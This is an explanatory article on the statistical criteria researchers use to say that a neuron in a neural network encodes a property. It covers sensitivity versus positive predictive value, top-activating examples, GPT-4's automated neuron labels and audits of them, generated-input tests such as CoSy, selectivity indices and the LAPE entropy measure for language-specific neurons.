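# Statistical criteria for saying that a neuron encodes a property

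## What does it mean to say that a neuron encodes a property?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights automatically, so no engineer decides what any one neuron will respond to. Researchers have to investigate this after training, and they usually report what they find as a label, such as "this neuron encodes French text". Depending on the researcher, such a label may be a claim about statistics, about causes, or about both.

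Formally, a neuron is a function from inputs to numbers, and a property is a function that gives, for each input, the probability between 0 and 1 that the property is present. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) use these definitions in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, though they call a property a "concept". In the simplest case, a person labels each photograph 1 if it shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The definition of a neuron also applies to other parts of a network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for anything in a network that yields one number per input. Units include weighted combinations of neurons, known as directions in activation space, and features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

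In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "neuron" more narrowly, for places where the network applies a function to each number separately, which makes the individual number a natural thing to study. Elsewhere, one could mix the numbers together and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. The model would behave identically but have entirely different "neurons".

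To compare a neuron with a property, researchers need a probing dataset, which records the neuron's activation on each input and whether that input has the property. The share of inputs that have the property is the base rate. Many comparisons also need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. There is no correct threshold, and the choice affects every later count. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated any activation above zero as active in the language model GPT-2 XL, while Yan and colleagues, in their simulations, used the highest 5% of activations.

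### Five claims behind one word

Suppose a researcher has labelled a neuron in a language model "French text". The label could mean any of these:

- The inputs that activate the neuron most strongly are French.
- The neuron responds more when the input is French than when it isn't.
- Someone who sees only the activation can tell whether the input is French.
- The neuron responds to French and to little else.
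- The model uses the activation to act on the fact that the text is French, for instance by carrying on in French.

The claim about the strongest responses covers only a handful of inputs, so it doesn't establish how the neuron responds to the others. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier. Measures based on top responses or average activation gave high scores to units that failed to respond to many images of their supposed object, responded to many images without it, or both.

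"Responds more when the property is present" is a weak claim, because it can be true of one neuron for many properties at once. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels: a state carries information, the information is in a usable form, or the system uses it. At the loosest level, any genuine statistical dependence counts as representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once. By that standard, our French neuron would encode accented letters and mentions of Paris just as much as French.

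What can be decoded from a signal depends on the decoder. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes so much further processing that a simple classifier would fail, even though the rest of the visual system succeeds. For a single neuron, the decoder can be as simple as a threshold, and it can detect a property from low activations as well as high ones. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes how to construct a neuron that activates when a concept is absent, using negative weights from the neurons that detect the concept and positive input from some other source. This neuron responds less when the concept is present, so the concept can be decoded from its low activations.

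A neuron is exclusive to a property if it responds to that property and little else. Gale and colleagues describe a strict version, called localist selectivity, in which every input with the property activates the neuron more than any input without it. Huang and colleagues test whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that fit its label, which combines two conditions. If the label is French text, a neuron fails the "all" condition when it doesn't activate on a French sentence, and the "only" condition when it activates on an English one.

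None of this shows that the model uses the activation. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish encoded information from used information, a distinction the field has since adopted. Information is encoded if it can be read from the activations. It is used if modifying the neurons changes the model's prediction, and only with respect to that property. They found that the two overlap only partly. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model is given "The year after 2023 is" and continues with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, then giving it the activation it has when the sentence mentions 2000 should make the model output 2001. If the output is still 2024, the neuron may well respond to years, but the model doesn't get the year from it on this task.

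Researchers often want to make several of these claims together. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues would say that a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is large on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if manipulating that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. This is a sensible standard, but each part needs separate evidence. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues grade claims on a finer, six-step scale and caution that a claim at one step does not necessarily imply the claim at the step before. The same is true of the five claims here.

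### Why neurons and properties seldom match one to one

All five claims are easiest to state if each neuron has one property and each property has one neuron, but usually neither holds. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, French text adds 1 to both activations, while a mention of a dog adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first neuron is then polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated properties, and French is spread over both neurons. Both properties can still be recovered, French from the sum of the activations and dogs from the difference. Shi and colleagues use a similar example, a 45-degree rotation of two properties, to show that mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own. When properties outnumber neurons, some sharing is unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that stored five properties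 in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, and called this superposition. It works when the properties are rare, because two of them then seldom occur together and interfere.

Some neurons in large language models clearly respond to more than one property, but it is still a hypothesis that superposition explains this, as Barez and colleagues point out. Neurons in the human brain can also respond to more than one thing. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" found in a human brain also responded to pictures of her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost perfectly the model's preference for a singular or plural verb, with the other neurons held at their average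 activations. This counts against the common view that single neurons are not a useful unit of study. But a label on any one of those 200 neurons describes only a small part of how the model chooses the verb form.

### Ten thousand inputs

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 inputs in a probing dataset are French text, so the property's base rate is 1%. At a given threshold, the neuron is active on 200 inputs, 80 of them French. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

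| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Neuron not active | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of inputs with the property on which the neuron is active:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{property}) = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

Positive predictive value is the share of active inputs that have the property:

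$$P(\text{property} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{80}{200} = 0.40$$

People often confuse these two fractions, which have the same numerator, 80. The neuron activates on four in five French inputs, but most of the inputs that activate it are not French. Papers also name the fractions inconsistently. Machine-learning papers, including the one by Yan and colleagues, normally call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by the same three researchers, swaps the names because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity rather than the reverse. It is safest to check which total is in the denominator.

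The base rate has a large effect on positive predictive value. Yan and colleagues simulate two cases in which the neuron is active on 5% of inputs. When the property is also present on 5% of inputs, sensitivity and positive predictive value are both 0.60. When the property is present on only 0.1% of inputs, sensitivity rises to 0.90, but positive predictive value falls to 0.018 because inputs without the property far outnumber those with it.

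The 120 active inputs that aren't French might be mistakes by a French detector. Or the neuron might respond to something wider, such as Romance languages, in which case the label is wrong. Baker and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in the brain area that responds to faces, which might also respond to an electrical outlet that looks like one. On a purely statistical view, the area represents "faces or face-like things" and makes no error. We can call its response to the outlet a misrepresentation only if we assume that its function is to detect faces. The counts in the table are consistent with either interpretation of the neuron. They also don't include the model's output, so they can't show whether the model uses the activation.

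### The rule behind a label

Where does "French" come from in the first place? Someone may begin with a property and search for a matching neuron, or begin with a neuron and search for a matching property; *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats these as two directions of one relation. Labelling goes from neuron to property, and most methods for it fit a single formula, which Yan and colleagues write out:

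$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(a, c; D)$$

Here $D$ is the probing dataset, $a$ is the list of the neuron's activations on it, $c$ is the list of marks for one candidate property, and $C$ is the set of candidates. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ scores how well $a$ and $c$ agree. The rule scores every candidate and keeps the best, so it always returns a property, even when every candidate fits badly, and it can never return one missing from $C$.

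Oikarinen and colleagues identify four choices that go into such a score. One is the measure of similarity, which can affect which label scores highest for the same neuron and pictures. They imagine a "pets" neuron and six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Scored by positive predictive value, "pet" gets 1, but so does "animal", because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. Scored by sensitivity, "pet" ties with "dog" and "cat" at 1, because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. They also compare 18 measures for faults of this kind.

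The source of the property marks also matters. Marks can come from an existing labelled dataset, paid raters, another model's guesses, or inputs generated to have the property. Huang and colleagues had a language model write test phrases for each label, put them into sentences, and then checked the results by hand; over 95% were valid. Some of the problems came from ambiguous labels. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, so two careful raters could mark the same sentence differently.

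Whether a neuron appears to encode a property can depend on the level of detail at which the two are compared. A neuron in a language model has an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a neuron in many image models has one for every patch of the picture. A researcher can compare these activations with labels for each token or pixel, or can first pool them into one number for the whole input, often by taking the maximum. If a neuron is active only on "le" in a French sentence of 20 tokens, it counts as detecting French when its activations are pooled by the maximum, but as missing 19 of the 20 tokens when each is scored separately.

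The score also depends on the dataset. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring method they were auditing used ten text excerpts, five from among the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Since "2001" is rare in ordinary text, the ten excerpts will almost never include it, so the label can get a perfect score. In a test set split evenly between "2000" and "2001", the neuron would not activate on half of the inputs where the label predicts it will.

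## What do a neuron's top-activating examples show?

The simplest way to label a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through the network, sorts them by the neuron's activation, and reads the top ten or twenty. For a language model, these are usually short excerpts with the tokens that most activate the neuron highlighted. If nearly all of them are French, the researcher labels the neuron "French text". The researcher doesn't have to label the dataset or list candidate properties first, so the method can suggest properties that no labelled dataset covers.

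### Positive predictive value in the extreme tail

Suppose 19 of the French neuron's top 20 inputs are French. This share is a positive predictive value with a very high threshold:

$$P(\text{property} \mid a \geq t_{20}) = \frac{19}{20} = 0.95$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on an input and $t_{20}$ is its activation on the twentieth input in the list. In the earlier example, the neuron was active on 200 of 10,000 inputs, 80 of them French, so its positive predictive value was only 0.40. This is consistent with 19 of the top 20 inputs being French, because only 61 of the other 180 active inputs, or about a third, are French. Someone who read those 180 instead would probably choose a different label.

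The top 20 inputs contain no information about the French inputs that don't activate the neuron. The example had 20 such inputs, but the list would be the same if there were 2,000. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *CoSy* to studies that ask people how well a label fits a neuron's top images, because those images cover only the extreme end of its activations. The list also depends on the dataset. In the language model BERT, researchers found neurons whose top examples suggested a different label in each dataset.

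Even so, the top-activating examples are a sensible place to start. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a reader can learn little from random inputs about what activates them. The French neuron is active on 2% of inputs, so there is about a two-in-three chance that none of 20 random inputs would activate it.

Some evidence also suggests that top examples lead to the right label when one exists. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a test of SASC, a method in which a language model summarizes the phrases that produce a unit's highest outputs. The test used artificial units with known labels, such as "contains sarcasm", whose output rose as a text came closer in meaning to the label. The summaries recovered 88% of the labels, and about 67% with added noise or a restricted corpus. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are inflated, because the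 phrases came from the same dataset as the labels. The artificial units were also built to have one property each, and real neurons often don't have just one.

### GPT-4 as the reader

Reading lists by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht set out the procedure:

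1. GPT-4 reads excerpts from the neuron's top 20 out of 50,000, with the activation on every token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then works from the label alone. It reads other excerpts and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, a step known as simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

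A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

The result depends on which excerpts are included. Random excerpts seldom activate the neuron, so a representative sample of its activations requires many of them. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, for which half the excerpts were among the neuron's top-activating ones. These scores were higher, but they give the highest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

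OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. It reported in its announcement that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for weighted combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718. One would expect this increase if properties are spread over several neurons, but the search also maximized the same score used to judge it.

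### An audit of the best labels

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues examined the highest-scoring labels. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each label, they checked whether the neuron was active on sentences containing words and phrases that fit the label. They also searched a large corpus for sentences that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those sentences fit the label.

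The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels ($P(\text{active} \mid \text{label}) = 0.64$), but only 50% of the text that activated them fit the labels ($P(\text{label} \mid \text{active}) = 0.50$). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But the original scores did not indicate which labels were better, since their correlation with F1 was about −0.1.

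Two features of the audit make these numbers look somewhat worse than they are. All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range tends to be weak even if the score separates good labels from terrible ones. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as active, so a label that describes the strong activations well is penalized for missing weak ones. Even so, the labels fail as descriptions of everything the neurons respond to, which is how a reader would naturally take them.

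The individual errors are more informative than the averages. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron was also active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and inactive on days of the week that didn't. Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but responded about as strongly to big changes. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels whose neurons were active on text that didn't fit, and for at least six of them the neuron responded to the opposite of the labelled property. More often, the extra text was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group of its own. Neurons with labels about the form of words, such as spelling, were active on 78% of the phrases that fit their labels, compared with 62% for neurons with other labels.

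How can a label with such errors score above 0.8? Take the neuron described earlier, which activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of the corpus contains it, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the error has a 0.5% chance of being detected. A random sample would need about 3,000 excerpts to have a 95% chance of including at least one with "2001".

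### Reading further down the list

The GPT-4 labels are now more than three years old, and much of the work since then has tried to cover what top examples leave out. Moderate activations are the easier gap to fill. Instead of reading only the top of the list, a researcher can divide it into bands and read a random sample from each. For the French neuron, the bands might look like this:

| Band | Inputs | French | Share French |
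|---|---|---|---|
| 20 highest activations | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Next 60 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Other active inputs | 120 | 25 | 21% |
| Not active | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2% |

Twenty inputs from each active band would be enough to show that "French" describes the strong activations but not the weak ones. Averaging the share of French inputs in each band, weighted by band size, gives the overall positive predictive value of 0.40.

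Larger samples have also become affordable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler test than simulation, in which a model reads the label and mixed excerpts and must identify which ones activated the unit. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

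But sampling alone usually won't find the French text that the neuron misses. Based on the last row of the table, a random sample of 100 inactive inputs would contain no French about four times in five. It is more efficient to start from the label and look for inputs that fit it.

### Generating the test inputs

Kopf and colleagues do this for image models by using an image generator to make pictures of the label. Their method, CoSy, compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, and computes two scores. The first, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph. It is about 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. The second is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of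 the activations on the control set.

On output neurons, where the correct label is the class that the neuron was trained to recognize, CoSy gave correct labels average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 in four models and random labels 0.44 to 0.49. The paper then used CoSy to compare three labelling methods on neurons in the second-to-last layer, whose correct labels are unknown. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of a neuron's top images, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 depending on the model, so some of its labels were no better than chance. The other two, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, mostly scored above 0.8. MILAN's low scores may partly reflect the limits of the image generator, because MILAN often produced labels such as "white areas", which are hard to generate images for.

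A label can also get a high AUC when it is much too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, generated pictures of pugs will activate it strongly, so the label "pug" can score well.

A label can have a high AUC but correlate only weakly with a neuron's activations on natural images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that has a language model propose a label, generates pictures of it, measures the neuron's activations and repeats the process. For one neuron, this replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting". Across six models, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95. On natural images, however, the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well each image matched the label averaged only about 0.05, though this was the best of the four methods tested. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the labels fit the full range of activations, but such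 a low correlation is weak support for that.

The exact figure isn't very reliable either. For the same layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of 0.03 in this comparison and 0.19 in another study with a similar measure. CoSy scores can also depend on the generator. LINE used the same generator as CoSy, and its scores fell when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different one.

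### Asking people about more than the top images

Human raters can judge natural images directly, but having them rate a whole dataset is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking one label against 50,000 images costs about $600. They found two ways to use far fewer ratings to estimate the correlation, across the whole dataset, between the neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled property.

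One was to choose the images cleverly. Images that combine a high activation with the property contribute most to the correlation, but they are rare, so a uniform sample mostly misses them. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, to guess which images had the property. They then sampled the informative images more often and gave each a smaller weight to compensate:

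$$q(x) \propto |\bar{a}(x)\,\bar{c}(x)|, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are the activation and SigLIP's estimate, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $p$ is the uniform probability of choosing an image. A fifth of the sampling remained uniform so that any image could be chosen. Sampling this way cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

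Their other problem was that raters were wrong about 23% of the time. When a property is rare, this means that most of the images a rater marks don't have it. If 100 of 10,000 images have the property, such a rater will correctly mark 77 of them and wrongly mark about 2,277 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image and using Bayes' rule to update it with every rating. Together the two techniques reduced the cost about 40-fold. With 180 images per label and three raters per image, they could check 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $2,160.

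Oikarinen and colleagues tested five labelling methods, and the best, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those two methods rely on top images, which leads to labels that are too specific.

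That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Linear Explanations picks its labels with SigLIP, the same model that guided the sampling and supplied the starting guesses for the ratings. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also tried giving every image the same starting guess. Linear Explanations still came first, by a smaller margin. Their automated tests also included a method that divides the activation range into five bands and labels each one. It did worse than several methods that use only the top activations, perhaps because its fixed list of candidate labels lacked the animal species that ResNet-50 distinguishes.

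### Neurons with several meanings

Single labels may also score badly because many neurons don't have a single meaning. When Oikarinen and colleagues let a version of Linear Explanations combine about four properties per neuron, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat", its automated score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The longer labels are more accurate but harder to understand.

Similar work on language models gives each neuron a list of labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a unit in GPT-2 XL with three quite different labels: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a". PRISM also measures how similar a unit's labels are. If they are all alike, the unit probably has one meaning, described in several ways.

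In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe a neuron's top excerpts, split the description into simple conditions, and group the conditions by similarity. The model then revises each group's label several times, based on how well the label predicts the neuron's activations. The researchers found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts depend on how the model splits the description and how finely the algorithm groups the conditions, so they don't establish that Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings as the other models' neurons.

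Revising the labels raised the average score in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Both scores come from the same sets of meanings, so the gain is evidence for revising labels but not for giving a neuron several. NeuronScope still starts with the excerpts that activate a neuron most, so a meaning that produces only moderate activations may never get a label.

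## When does firing more often for a property justify a label?

To go beyond a neuron's strongest activations, a researcher can compare all the inputs that have the property with all those that don't. The simplest comparison is of firing rates, the share of each group on which the neuron is active:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{active} \mid \text{property}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{no property})$$

The French neuron in the earlier table was active on 80 of 100 French inputs and 120 of 9,900 others, so its difference in firing rates is 0.80 − 0.012 = 0.788. The maximum is 1, and a neuron that fires at the same rate in both groups gets 0. The neuron is a very good French detector by this measure, even though 60% of the inputs that activate it aren't French. There are 99 times as many non-French inputs as French ones, so firing on only 1.2% of them produces more activations than firing on 80% of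 the French inputs.

Unlike positive predictive value, the difference between the two rates doesn't depend on the base rate, because each rate is calculated within its own group. If the rates stayed the same but only one input in 1,000 were French, just 6% of the active inputs would be French, and the difference would still be 0.788. This makes the difference easy to compare across datasets, but a high value justifies only the claim that the neuron responds much more often to French than to other text. To claim that activity indicates French, a researcher also needs the positive predictive value at a realistic base rate.

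### One unit, two thresholds

The difference also depends on the threshold for counting the neuron as active. For each AlexNet unit, Gale and colleagues tried every class at every threshold and kept the combination with the largest difference in firing rates, a score known as maximum informedness. One unit scored 0.82 for Monarch butterflies. But only 1,241 of the 721,536 images showed Monarchs, and over 99% of the images that activated the unit above the threshold showed something else.

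With a much stricter threshold, which only the top 60 images pass, the results are reversed:

| | Threshold with the largest difference | Top 60 images only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rates | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Share of active images that are Monarchs | under 1% | 98% |

Of those 60 images, 59 were Monarchs, but they made up only 5% of all the Monarchs. Another 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Someone who saw only one column of the table could call the unit an excellent butterfly detector or a useless one, depending on which column they saw. Gale and colleagues suggest a reasonable minimum for calling a unit a "detector", which is that at some single threshold it should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold used in the earlier table, the French neuron has 80 hits and 20 misses but 120 false alarms, so it meets only the first condition.

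Zero is the most common threshold. It is a natural choice for neurons with the ReLU activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero, because a neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer. Zero is only a convention in models such as Llama, whose activation functions can produce negative numbers.

### Comparing average activations

A comparison of averages needs no threshold. Suppose the French neuron's average activation is 2.4 on French inputs and 0.3 on the rest. The mean activation difference is then 2.1. That number means little by itself, because the scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary: one could make all its activations ten times larger, divide its outgoing weights by ten, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The difference would now be 21. Dividing by a standard deviation removes the problem:

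$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{property}} - \mu_{\text{no property}}}{\sigma}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.7, the standardised difference is 3, whatever the scale. CoSy's second score is a difference of this kind.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used an unstandardised version to find neurons for location names. Their method, which comes from Antverg and Belinkov, ranks neurons by the absolute difference between the average activation for one label and the average for each other label, added up over the other labels:

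$$r(z) = \sum_{z' \neq z} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

Here $q(z)$ is the neuron's average activation on words with label $z$. The method is fast because it requires only averaging and sorting. But the absolute value discards the direction of the difference, so a neuron that fires less on locations can rank as high as one that fires more on them. With several labels, the ranking can also pick the wrong neuron. For example, a neuron that averages 30 on dates and 0 on both locations and people scores 30 for locations, while one that averages 5 on locations and 0 on the others scores only 10, even though only the second responds to locations. Comparing locations with everything else as a single group, as Lo and colleagues suggest, makes this less likely.

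Averages also don't show how the activations are distributed. A neuron with an activation of 100 on 2% of French inputs and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with an activation of 2 on all of them.

### The class selectivity index

Another way to remove the scale is to divide by the sum of the averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted such an index from neuroscience:

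$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class where that average is highest, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. For the French neuron, the index is (2.4 − 0.3) / (2.4 + 0.3) = 0.78. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average for every class and 1 if only one class activates it. This range holds only when activations can't be negative, as in the ReLU networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. With averages of 0.5 and −0.4, the index would be 9.

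The index is easy to misread because it is based on a ratio. The butterfly unit scored 0.92, which means that its average activation on Monarchs was 24 times its average on other images. The unit was inactive on about 83% of all images, which pulls the second average close to zero and makes the ratio large. High scores are also common. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested in one layer of AlexNet, 1,487 scored above 0.9, but only 14 had top-60 lists in which over 90% of the images came from one class.

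The preferred class isn't always a sensible label either. For another AlexNet unit, the class with the highest average activation was "monitor", but people described images generated to activate the unit as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information. Under both measures, a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the network's performance.

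### Entropy across languages

When the candidate properties form a set, such as languages, a researcher can compare all the firing rates at once. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, do this with a score called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of up to seven languages through several models, and recorded the share $p_k$ of tokens in each language $k$ on which a neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled the shares to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

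$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of six other languages. If we divide each rate by the sum of all seven, French has 83% of the total. The entropy of these shares is 1.08 bits, compared with 2.81 bits for a neuron that is equally active in all seven languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

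Rescaling discards the overall level of activity. A neuron with rates of 6% and 0.2% would also have an entropy of 1.08 bits. Tang and colleagues therefore added a floor at the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In the largest LLaMA-2 model the floor was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half the tokens in at least one language. Under this rule, a neuron active on 40% of French tokens and on nothing else doesn't qualify.

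A "language-specific" neuron can be specific to more than one language. If our neuron were also active on 60% of Spanish tokens, its entropy would be 1.49 bits, still far below the maximum. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explains that LAPE can count such a neuron as specific to both languages. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same neurons, probably because the two languages share characters.

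Keeping the lowest 1% also always produces a list, even if no neuron is especially selective, and the list depends on which languages are compared. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, criticise this dependence. A neuron that responds to Devanagari script, for instance, will look specific to Hindi until someone adds Marathi, which uses the same script. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, similarly struggled to find neurons specific to C#, which closely resembles several other programming languages in their set. They also warn that LAPE is highly sensitive to its two cut-offs.

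Mondal and colleagues also object to the threshold of zero, since negative activations can carry information. They propose the 90th percentile instead, which selected largely different neurons from LAPE's. But their formula sets the percentile separately for each neuron and language. Any neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile for French on about 10% of French inputs, so the formula as written can't single out French neurons. Computing each neuron's percentile across all the languages together would avoid this.

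Even a neuron that passes every cut-off may have the wrong label. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote sentences from non-Latin scripts in Latin letters and repeated the LAPE selection. In Llama 3.2 1B, LAPE selected almost entirely different neurons for Hindi in its usual script and Hindi in Latin letters. Across languages, of the neurons selected for at least one version, typically less than 30% were selected for both. The overlap between the Latin-letter neurons and the English neurons was also near zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the sets much less.

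A strict cut-off exaggerates such differences, because a neuron just inside the lowest 1% for one version and just outside it for the other counts as not shared. Still, "Hindi in Devanagari" is a better label than "Hindi" for many of these neurons. Hindi text on Wikipedia is nearly always in Devanagari, so comparing firing rates on that text could not have separated the two properties.

### Combining several criteria

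In practice, researchers often use firing rates to filter neurons and another score to rank them. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and a sparse autoencoder on each of its eight layers. They wrote 665 short prompts and marked each for 11 concepts, such as marriage, wealth and duty. They then labelled the features in four steps:

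1. Count a feature as active if its activation exceeds 5.0, and keep it if it is active on between 5 and 150 prompts.
2. For each concept, compute the difference in firing rates and discard the pair unless the difference is positive.
3. Rank the remaining concepts by average precision and make the best one the feature's primary label.
4. Add the runner-up as a secondary label if it is strong enough, and record the gap between the two as a share of the higher score.

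To calculate average precision, one sorts the prompts from highest to lowest activation. At each prompt with the concept, one computes the share of prompts so far that have it, and then averages these shares. If the three prompts about marriage are first, second and fifth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87. This tests the whole ranking, which makes up for the weak requirement in the second step, which a feature unrelated to the concept would meet about half the time.

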